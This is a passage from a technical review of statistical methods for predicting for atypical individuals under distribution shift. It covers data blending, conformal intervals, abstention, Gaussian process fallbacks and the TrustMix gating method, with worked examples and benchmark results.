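The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Suppose five coefficients are estimated from the person's own data with a variance of 0.1 each, and the source estimates have no variance. Blending then cuts the person's error by about two-thirds if the source is exactly right, but by only about 3% if every source coefficient is off by 1. The guarantee applies only to the average error over inputs like those in the person's own record, so the blend can still be worse at a particular input.

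In simulations by Chen, Owen and Shi, with 1,000 observations in the small sample and 10,000 in the large one, the penalised version did better than this weighted average. With ten coefficients and no bias, its error was 1.15 times the error under an ideal choice of λ, compared with 3.18 times for the small sample alone and 1.01 times for simple pooling. However, the error of simple pooling grows without limit as the bias increases.

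When a model has more coefficients than the person has outcomes, the analyst can keep most of the source's coefficients and refit only a few, such as the intercept. With 20 outcomes and a noise variance of 1, fitting five coefficients from the person's own data gives fitted values with an average variance of 0.25, while fitting only an intercept gives 0.05. Fitting only the intercept works well if the person's outcomes are always 2 points higher than the source predicts, but badly if the person responds to the inputs differently.

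### Divide-and-shrink

Wang and Lin extend the guarantee beyond linear regression. Their estimator, dShrink, needs only the fitted coefficients from each population and a measure of their uncertainty, so hospitals don't have to share patient records. It has four steps:

1. Combine the source and target coefficients, giving more weight to the more precise ones, as if the populations were the same.
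2. Subtract the result from the target's own coefficients, which leaves a gap.
3. Shrink the combined coefficients and the gap towards zero, each by its own factor.
4. Add the two together.

The share of the gap that dShrink keeps is

max(0, 1 − c / (squared size of the gap))

where c is the gap's total variance minus twice its largest variance in any direction, or zero if that is negative. Take five coefficients with own-data variances of 0.1 and a source with no variance, so that c = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the squared gap is 0.5, about what chance alone would produce, dShrink keeps 40% of it. If the squared gap is 5, it keeps 94% and stays close to the person's own data.

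If the estimates are normally distributed, dShrink's expected error is never higher than that of the estimate from the target's own data alone, however much the populations differ. Wang and Lin found that choosing both shrinkage factors jointly, by minimising an unbiased estimate of the error, was unstable and sometimes did worse than using the target's own data alone.

The guarantee provides no improvement when estimating a single number. With one coefficient, the total variance equals the largest variance, so c is zero and dShrink returns the person's own estimate unchanged. The same happens if the analyst cares only about the prediction at one input x*, because that prediction depends on a single combination of the coefficients. A safe blend can therefore lower a person's average error over many predictions, but it isn't guaranteed to improve any particular one.

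Wang and Lin tested dShrink on US birth records from 2015, using 25 variables to predict infant deaths among children of Southeast Asian mothers. There were about 50,000 such births, and only about 0.4% of the infants died. The sources were about 3.4 million births to Black and White mothers. In 200 resampled datasets, the methods had these errors:

| Method | Scaled squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
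|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 3.39 | 93% |
| Precision-weighted pooling | 3.01 | 25% |
| Data-enriched logistic regression | 3.42 | Not reported |
| dShrink | 1.83 | 92% |

Pooling lowered the average error, but its intervals contained the true coefficient only a quarter of the time. Data-enriched logistic regression did slightly worse than using the target data alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers linear regression with normal noise. The target here is a population of tens of thousands, so the test shows little about a person with 20 outcomes, for whom the normal approximation may be poor.

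### Blending or choosing

A theoretical result seems to make blending unnecessary. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) study federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together without sending their data to a central server. They compare one shared model with purely local models, each trained on a single user's data, and prove that one or the other is always minimax optimal up to constant factors.

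Let R² measure how far users' best parameters lie from their average, and suppose each of m users has n outcomes. Leaving out constants, the errors are:

- **Shared model:** 1/(mn) + R²
- **Local models:** 1/n
- **The best that any method can guarantee:** 1/(mn) + min(R², 1/n)

The shared model matches the best guarantee when R² is below 1/n, and the local models match it when R² is above 1/n. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, and the lower bound also assumes that users have similar amounts of data.

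This is compatible with the case for blending because the result holds only "up to constant factors". In the earlier notation, choosing the better of the two predictions gives an error of min(b², v), and the best blend gives vb²/(v + b²). The blend's error is always lower, but never by more than half. The reduction is largest when b² = v. If both are 0.1, for example, choosing gives 0.10 and blending gives 0.05. Halving the error makes no difference in a theorem that ignores constant factors, but any improvement, even one of 0.1%, counts in an inadmissibility theorem. Wang and Lin similarly point out that a guarantee about how fast the error shrinks does not imply a smaller error.

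Chen, Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice. They suggest training both and keeping whichever has the lower test error. This is sensible for a user with thousands of outcomes, but with only ten, the comparison would be about as unreliable as the test in the earlier table.

The theorem also has a version for the average user and a version for each user, and the difference matters for atypical people. In the population where 5% of users have a squared bias of 1, the average squared bias is 0.06, which is below v = 0.1. The shared model therefore has the lower error on average, even though it gives the atypical users an error of 1.00 instead of 0.10. The version for each user requires everybody to lie within R of the average, so one very unusual user makes R large for all. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out, a bound on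 the average error only weakly limits the error for any one user. With 1,000 users who have equal amounts of data, one user's error could be 1,000 times the average.

### Ways to combine the data

| Design | What the analyst combines | What controls the person's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpolation | Own and population data in one training set | The weight on the person's cases |
| Model interpolation | The predictions of an own model and a population model | The weight on the own model |
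| Clustering | Data from people in the same group | The number of groups |
| Fine-tuning | A population model and further training on own data | The learning rate and number of steps |
| Hierarchical prior | Own data and a distribution of parameters across people | The spread of that distribution |

Model interpolation applies the blend described above to whole models. It requires a useful model trained on the person's data alone, but Mansour and colleagues note that keyboard users typically supply hundreds of examples, while the models have millions of parameters. Data interpolation and fine-tuning avoid the need for a separate personal model by training a single model. Fine-tuning is popular and takes little compute, but the model may lose what it learned from the population. Mansour and colleagues' data-interpolation method, Dapper, reduces this risk by mixing the person's data with a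 random sample of population data during the final training. It chooses the relative weight of the two by cross-validation.

Mansour and colleagues cluster users by training several models at once. Their method assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's data, trains each model on its assigned users, and repeats the two steps. Because it groups people by prediction error instead of by their inputs, it can, in principle, find people who share an unusual relation between inputs and outcome, but it can't help someone whose relation nobody else shares.

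A **hierarchical prior** treats each person's bias as a draw from a distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the best weight on the source is v/(v + τ²). This is the earlier formula with the person's own squared bias replaced by its population average, τ². Everyone with the same amount of data therefore gets the same weight, and atypical people still suffer negative transfer.

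A prior that reserves some probability for a different kind of person works much better. Suppose 95% of people have biases with variance 0.01 and 5% have biases with variance 1. After ten outcomes, Bayes' rule gives the source prediction a weight of 0.89 for someone whose average differs from it by 0.3, 0.50 for a gap of 1, and 0.10 for a gap of 1.5. However, the source prediction still gets about half the weight for a person with a bias of 1, because typical people are far more numerous and one in a few hundred of them would show a gap that large by chance.

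### Tests on handwriting and health data

Mansour and colleagues compared most of these designs on characters handwritten by 3,400 people. For the 2,500 writers used in training, one shared model averaged 84.3% accuracy and two clusters averaged 89.1%. Fine-tuning, data interpolation and model interpolation all reached about 90% when they started from the shared model, with no significant difference between them. Results for the other 900 writers were nearly identical. Starting from the clusters instead added at most 0.2 points. Once a model has some of the person's own data, the choice of design therefore seems to matter little on this task.

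*Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (Yang, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate design on data from phones and wearable devices. The model trains on the person's own data and on data from similar people, with weights that change during training. It also uses dissimilar people, through a penalty that keeps its internal representation of the person's data different from its representation of theirs. The study used the earlier half of each person's record for training and the later half for testing. The table gives typical prediction errors (root mean squared error) for a small neural network, so lower is better.

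| Task | Population | Own data only | All data merged | Fine-tuned | Clustered | Adaptive support users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 33.2 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Positive mood | 27.1 | 17.2 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Negative mood | 23.1 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Glucose after meals | 2,760 | 3,825 | 2,538 | 2,988 | 2,755 | 5,825 |
| Next day's sleep | 0.399 | 0.451 | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.340 |

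The results broadly follow the weight formula. In the mood data, which cover 20 people for a year, predictions from the person's own data were much more accurate than the population model's. The population model was more accurate in the glucose data, which cover only about ten days per person. For both mood tasks, fine-tuning and clustering did worse on average than own data alone, which is negative transfer. However, the paper reports exactly the same own-data error for positive and negative mood, which may be a copying mistake.

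The new method was best on four of the five tasks, but its glucose error was more than twice the population model's and well above the error from using the individual's data alone. The adaptive weights contributed to this error, since fixing the weights instead of learning them reduced it to 5,107. Yang and colleagues report that the weights kept fluctuating during training on this dataset, and suggest treating such instability as a warning of too little data. The failure also depended on the network. With a transformer, the method's glucose error was 2,524, close to the 2,486 from merging all the data.

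The method's weighting is unclear. According to the text, people whose data fit the model better get more weight, but the printed formula gives them less.

Neither study reports results for atypical people. Both give averages, and average accuracy can rise by five points even if accuracy falls for a few writers. Yang and colleagues trained both a blended model and an own-data model for every person, so they could easily count how many people the blend harmed. The simulations by Chen, Owen and Shi and by Wang and Lin show errors separately for small and large differences from the source, but their targets are simulated populations.

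The nearest evidence from real data comes from a study of US states by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in which a few labelled cases from the target state helped the worst source-target pairs most. But 32 cases from different residents of a state may be more informative than 32 readings from one person in the same fortnight.

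## Wider intervals, abstention and fallback predictions

Blending requires some of the person's own outcomes. An analyst who knows only the inputs x* can instead widen the interval around the prediction, withhold the prediction, or move it towards a safer default.

### Conformal intervals

**Conformal prediction** builds intervals around the output of any predictor. The simplest version has four steps:

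1. Fit the predictor on one part of the source data.
2. For each of the n remaining cases, the calibration cases, record the size of the error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give every new person the interval f(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 95th smallest error. If a new person comes from the source, their error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the interval's coverage, the probability that it contains their outcome, is at least 95%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the predictor or the shape of the data.

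However, this coverage is an average over people. In the running example, q is about 1.98 for the straight line fitted to plenty of source data. The interval's coverage is 95% at x = 0, 68% at x = 4 and 34% at x = 5. It is 53% for the conditionally atypical person at x = 0 whose average outcome is 2.

### Weighting the calibration errors

Averaged over a target of N(3,1), coverage of these intervals falls to about 82%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving each calibration error a weight proportional to the density ratio w. The new person also gets a weight, and their share of the total is

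w(x*) / (w(x*) + Σ w(xᵢ))

The new q is the smallest value for which calibration errors of q or less account for at least 95% of the total weight. The new person's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If that person's weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite q is large enough and the interval covers every possible outcome.

For this target, w(x) = exp(3x − 4.5). The weights of 99 source cases typically add up to about 30. (Their expected total is 99, but most of that comes from cases too rare to appear in a sample of this size.)

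| New person's x | Density ratio | Share of the total weight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04% | Finite |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.7% | Finite |
| 2 | 4.5 | 13% | Infinite |
| 4 | 1,808 | 98% | Infinite |

Everyone beyond about x = 1.65, or 91% of the target population, gets an infinite interval. With 10,000 calibration cases, the cut-off moves out to about x = 3.5. Giving the person at x = 4 a finite interval would take roughly 40,000 calibration cases.

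Weighting works well when the shift is smaller. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. After they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. Coverage varied more between random splits of the data than it did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

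A finite weighted interval can still be wrong for an unusual person. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source population and about 1% of an otherwise identical target population. The density ratio for its members is about 21. With 1,000 calibration cases, a member's share of the weight is about 2%, so they get a finite interval. Yet there is a 61% chance that the calibration data contain nobody from the subgroup. Because the subgroup is small, the intervals could miss every member and still reach 95% coverage in the target population.

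The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, as is the false alarm rate of a conformal p-value. Pournaderi shows how far to raise the nominal level so that a chosen share of calibration sets reach the target coverage. The required increase depends mainly on the average density ratio among the 5% of target people with the highest ratios, and much less on the maximum ratio. In this example, that average is about 5 and the maximum is 21.

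### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each individual

A patient wants an interval that is reliable for someone with their own inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far their blood pressure should fall after treatment. The doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Ruling this out would require

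P(Y is in the interval | X = x) ≥ 95%

for almost every x, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that any method with this property must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. With continuous inputs, that means almost everybody.

Suppose a method gives a finite interval at x*, and a second world is identical except in a tiny region around x*, where outcomes lie far outside that interval. If the region is small enough, the source sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it. The data will then look the same in both worlds, so the method will give the same interval and be wrong in the second. Without further assumptions, the only protection is an interval that contains every possible outcome. *Conditional predictive inference with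 Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports similar results for intervals around the average or median outcome at x, so predicting these instead of an individual's outcome does not avoid the problem.

A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if every miss fell in one such group, at most 5% of its members would be missed. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. To extend the guarantee to every group as small as one person in 1,000, the analyst would need 99.995% coverage overall, with intervals about twice as wide as the ordinary ones and at least 19,999 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude approach.

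The analyst can get more useful guarantees by restricting the groups they must cover, for instance to patients with similar inputs. In *Conformal prediction with localization*, Guan (2019) gives more weight to calibration cases near the new person. In one simulation where the noise grew with distance from zero, ordinary conformal intervals had the same width everywhere, while the width of the local ones closely matched changes in the noise. Guan also shows that local weighting can reduce overall coverage below the stated level unless the method adjusts for it.

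Hore and Barber's *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) centres the weights on a random point near the person, which guarantees overall coverage and gives approximate coverage among similar people. But local methods need enough cases near the person. If all cases within 0.5 of the person get equal weight and all others get none, a finite 95% interval without any adjustment requires at least 19 cases within that distance. At x = 4 in the running example, that would take about 83,000 source cases.

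Analysts can also specify a class of possible shifts in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage for every covariate shift in that class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that analysts seldom know the right class and that the resulting prediction sets may be too large to be useful.

### How intervals performed outside the training data

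*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95% coverage, under no shift, a mild shift with overlap and a severe shift. The data describe machines, buildings and materials, so they are only indirect evidence about people. The severe shift put every target case outside the source range in five datasets and changed the relation between inputs and outcome in the other two.

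| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Interval width, severe shift | Prediction error, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.180 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.209 |

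Widths and errors are given as fractions of the outcome's full range. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage under the severe shift averaged 46% where the methods had to extrapolate and 81% where the relation had changed. A changed relation is harder to detect than extrapolation, but it lowered coverage less in these datasets.

In one dataset on the heating needs of buildings, the training buildings had glazing of up to 25% and the test buildings had 40%. Methods based on decision trees predicted about 22.8 units for the test buildings, the value they learned for 25% glazing, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value for between 2% and 4% of the test buildings. Conformal calibration did not help, because it widened the intervals by an amount that suited the training buildings.

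The ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were still too narrow. An analyst with some target outcomes might fix this by stretching every interval by the same factor. That would not work for ordinary split conformal intervals, which have the same width for everyone.

When the researchers drew calibration records from jet engines already used to train the model, the coverage of split conformal intervals on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, even without a shift. The same mistake is easy to make with patient records, so a hospital with several records per patient should keep all of one patient's records on the same side of the split.

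### Abstention

Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as a refusal to predict. Under severe shift, their weighted conformal method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. In the four datasets where it gave any finite intervals, the coverage of those intervals averaged 88%. In a dataset on concrete strength, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

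Small calibration samples caused many of the refusals. Under mild shift, the method refused 76% of cases in a dataset with an effective sample size of 7, and at most 1% in datasets where it was above 120. Using the exact density ratio did not reduce refusals. On the six datasets where the ratio was known, the method refused 28% of cases when it used the exact ratio and 26% when it used an estimate.

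Setting a threshold turns any deviation or uncertainty score into a refusal rule. A **risk-coverage curve** plots the average loss among people who get a prediction (the risk) against the share of people who get one (the coverage), for every possible threshold. If the score is useful, the system refuses the people with the largest errors first, so the average loss falls as it answers fewer people.

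Suppose 95% of the people in the running example follow the source distribution and 5% have x = 4. The analyst fits the straight line to 100 source cases and makes no prediction for the people whose x is furthest from zero.

| Share of people answered | Average squared error among them | Share of the people at x = 4 answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.16 | 100% |
| 95% | 1.04 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 0% |

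Refusing to make predictions for 5% of people cuts the average error by a tenth, but only because it leaves out the atypical group, and the predictor becomes no more accurate for anyone. Similarly, the adult chest X-ray software looked much more accurate in young patients once researchers excluded the youngest children and all findings of an enlarged heart. A hospital that adopted those exclusions could report the higher accuracy while giving toddlers no predictions.

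Subgroup averages can also hide refusals. On the six datasets with known weights, Lawal and colleagues report that weighting raised coverage in the worst-covered subgroup from 83% to 92%, but the 92% figure includes only the cases that the weighted method answered. A hospital should therefore publish each subgroup's refusal rate alongside its error rate.

The rule also gives predictions in some cases where it should abstain. One example is the conditionally atypical person at x = 0, whose expected squared error is 4.6, compared with 3.4 for the person at x = 4.

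Whether refusal helps a person depends on what happens next. If a specialist takes over and predicts better, the person benefits. If staff instead assume that the person is average, the expected squared error for the person at x = 4 rises from 3.4 to about 31. Lawal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a loss that penalises refusals as well as errors, which would at least make this harm visible.

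### Gaussian processes return to their prior

A system that must always answer needs something to predict when the main predictor is unreliable. Gaussian processes have such a fallback built in. The analyst chooses a prior mean, which is the prediction in the absence of data, and a kernel, which sets how strongly outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. With outcomes measured from the prior mean, the prediction and its variance at x* are

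prediction = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

Here K holds the kernel values between source cases, k* holds those between x* and each source case, y holds the source outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is for the function's value, so an interval for an outcome must also include the noise variance σ². With a common kernel such as the Gaussian, every entry of k* approaches zero as x* moves far from the source cases, so the prediction approaches the prior mean and the variance approaches its prior value.

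Suppose there is one noise-free source case whose outcome is 2 above the prior mean, and the prior variance is 1. The table uses two Gaussian kernels, one of which fades half as fast with distance as the other.

| Distance from the source case | Prediction, fast kernel | Variance, fast kernel | Prediction, slow kernel | Variance, slow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
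| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The model's kernel therefore determines how far from the training data its predictions still rely on them, and source data are a poor guide to choosing it. In the study by Lawal and colleagues, the default kernel gave 100% coverage on a ship-turbine wear dataset at higher speeds than any in training, but only because the intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. The kernel that did best on source data reduced coverage to 80%. In the heating data, choosing the kernel in the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

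The reversion also made the heating predictions less accurate. At 40% glazing, the true value was 25.4 units, while the Gaussian process predicted 21.9 and the tree-based methods predicted 22.8. The Gaussian process's intervals were still far more likely to contain the true value.

### TrustMix

Exact Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, and many developers already have a trained network that they do not want to replace. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, add a similar fallback to an existing network. Some networks already drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, but TrustMix lets the developer choose where the prediction goes. It works as follows:

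1. **Measure deviation.** Compute D(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input's learned features and the average training features. For deep networks, average this over several layers.
2. **Set the trust.** Pass D(x) through a small network g and compute the gate T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(g(D(x)))). All of g's weights are positive, so T can never rise as the deviation grows, and it approaches zero for extreme inputs.
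3. **Mix.** Predict the distribution T(x) · p_model(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y | x).

The developer fits the gate on held-out source data, choosing the parameters that minimise the log loss. The original network does not change. By default, the fallback for a numerical outcome is a bell curve with the mean and variance of the network's own predictions on the training data. TrustMix then replaces the mixture with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance:

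mean = T·f + (1 − T)·μ₀

variance = T·σ_f² + (1 − T)·σ₀² + T(1 − T)(f − μ₀)²

The last term of the variance widens the interval when the network's prediction differs from the fallback's. For classifiers, TrustMix mixes the raw outputs and then converts the result to probabilities.

In the running example, the straight line predicts 4.1 for the person at x = 4, with a noise variance of 1. The default fallback has mean 0.1 and variance 1. The true average is 5.6.

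| Gate T | Prediction | Variance | Squared bias | Expected log loss | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (line only) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.54 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.61 | 2.31 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 12.25 | 3.05 | 81% |
| 0 (fallback only) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 30.25 | 16.54 | 0.02% |

Mixing in a small amount of the fallback improves the log loss and the coverage, even though the fallback is very poor and the predicted value gets worse. The improvement comes entirely from the wider distribution. That wider distribution would help a doctor deciding whether to order another test, but a doctor who sets a dose from the predicted value would do better with the original line.

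The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues shows the same difference between methods. Under severe shift, the method with split conformal intervals had the smallest prediction errors, but its intervals covered only 48% of outcomes. The Gaussian process had larger errors, and its intervals covered 70%.

### Results with TrustMix

The table gives results for numerical outcomes on shifted data. Lower losses are better, and losses can be negative because the outcomes are continuous. Distance-aware scaling is a simpler method that uses the same deviation score to widen the intervals without changing the prediction.

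| Shifted data | Loss, original network | Loss, distance-aware scaling | Loss, TrustMix | Coverage, original network | Coverage, TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs of faces (UTK-Face) | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 | 60% | 83% |
| Weather in new places and periods | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.24 | 89% | 85% |
| Ship engine power in unusual conditions | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 | 93% | 91% |
| Google Play reviews | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 86% | 91% |
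| Tripadvisor reviews | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 77% | 86% |
| Yelp reviews | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 79% | 87% |

Distance-aware scaling, without any fallback, achieved about nine-tenths of the most striking improvement, the fall from 8.36 to 1.57 on UTK-Face. The fallback's main contribution there was to keep the intervals narrow enough to be useful, since distance-aware scaling covered 85% of outcomes with intervals about seven times as wide as TrustMix's. On the reviews, the fallback added almost nothing. The shift in UTK-Face came from blurring and otherwise corrupting photographs, so the result does not show how well TrustMix works for people whose faces are unlike those in the training data.

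TrustMix did not always perform best. Its intervals covered fewer outcomes than the original network's on the weather and ship data. On the weather data, another network averaged several predictions, each made with random units switched off, and then rescaled its variance. It had a loss of 0.26 and covered 93% of outcomes. Ziomek and colleagues note that they fitted every method to minimise log loss, not to reach a given coverage. They do not report accuracy or average prediction error, so the results cannot show whether TrustMix improved any of the predictions themselves.

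The gate can work only if deviation is related to error. Across nine comparisons, the average rank correlations between D(x) and the network's loss on individual cases were all positive and statistically significant, ranging from 0.08 for the ship data to 0.49 for UTK-Face. Noise in individual outcomes lowers such correlations, as it did for polygenic scores, so even a weak one can reflect a real rise in expected loss. On the ship data, though, TrustMix reduced the loss more on ordinary cases (from −0.35 to −0.58) than on shifted ones, so the benefit was not specific to unusual inputs.

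The gate learns from the most unusual people in the held-out source data. When Ziomek and colleagues removed those cases, performance on shifted data usually fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. For someone more unusual than anyone in the held-out data, the design guarantees only that trust will not rise, and how fast it falls is extrapolated.

ImageNet is a harder test of the fallback. Ziomek and colleagues sorted heavily corrupted photographs into five groups by deviation, and the fallback alone did not beat the base model in any group. The mixture still had a lower loss than either. The base model in this comparison appears to be the rescaled version inside TrustMix, since the original network did slightly better than the mixture overall. The table compares TrustMix with the original networks on these photographs.

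| Network | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, TrustMix | Log loss, original | Log loss, TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| ResNet-152 | 4.0 points | 6.9 points | 3.49 | 3.67 |

The difference in calibration for ViT-B/16 is within sampling error, and TrustMix made ResNet-152 worse on both measures. The paper's statement that TrustMix had the lowest or joint lowest calibration error on every shifted dataset is therefore true for ResNet-152 only if the comparison leaves out the unmodified network. On ordinary photographs, TrustMix reduced calibration error from 5.8 to 1.8 points for ViT-B/16 and from 13.2 to 1.7 for ResNet-152. The other recalibration methods also helped there, but most of them did more harm than TrustMix on the corrupted photographs.

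### Choosing the fallback

In simulations with ten inputs, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on values between −1 and 1 and tested them on values between −2 and 2. TrustMix reduced the loss from the original network's 18.99 to 1.44. Replacing the default fallback with the true distribution of outcomes reduced it to 1.41. This test favours the default, because the researchers drew the true functions from a Gaussian process whose average is the same far from the data as near it. In the running example, where outcomes keep rising with x, full reversion increases the expected loss at x = 4 from 2.54 to 16.54.

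The default also omits part of the ordinary spread of outcomes because it uses the variance of the network's predictions. In the running example, that variance is 1, while the variance of outcomes is about 2.

A developer who knows something about the target can choose a better fallback than the source average. For software trained on adults, published averages for children would probably be a safer fallback for a child than the adult average. Those averages would have to come from outside the source data, and they would still ignore how this child differs from other children. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen fallback can make predictions worse under large shifts.

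### A hard switch or a gradual gate

TrustMix reduces trust in the predictor gradually, whereas a hard switch uses the predictor up to some threshold and the fallback beyond it. Weighted conformal prediction behaves like a hard switch, because the interval goes from finite to infinite when a person's share of the total weight rises from 4.9% to 5.1%.

Near the threshold, a hard switch makes the prediction very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the switch in the running example is at x = 3.5, a person measured at 3.4 gets a prediction of 3.5, and a person measured at 3.6 gets 0.1. The threshold is also hard to choose when nobody knows where the predictor starts to fail.

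A gradual gate hedges against that uncertainty. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the line's distribution or the fallback's distribution is right for the person at x = 4. Using either one alone gives an expected log loss of 5.4 and an expected squared bias of 8. An equal mixture reduces these to 2.1 and 4. Ziomek and colleagues did not compare TrustMix with a hard switch, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain with real data and a learned gate.

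Hedging by blending predictions makes less sense when the output is an action. If one plan steers a car left around an obstacle and another steers right, following their average would drive the car straight into it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment stage in which a self-driving system detects an unfamiliar situation, assesses how serious it is and triggers a fallback strategy. For example, a rule-based fallback could have the car slow down and assume that a cyclist will keep the same speed and direction. Engineers can test such a rule separately before anyone relies on it, which is harder with a blend whose proportions change from case to case.

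A system could use both a hard switch and a gradual loss of trust, since an input can be unfamiliar for different reasons. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector developed for European roads. A Chinese road sign is outside the conditions for which the developers established safety, so a hard switch is appropriate however confident the detector is. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the detector may not have learned it well. Reducing trust gradually in that case would let the car keep using whatever the detector did learn.
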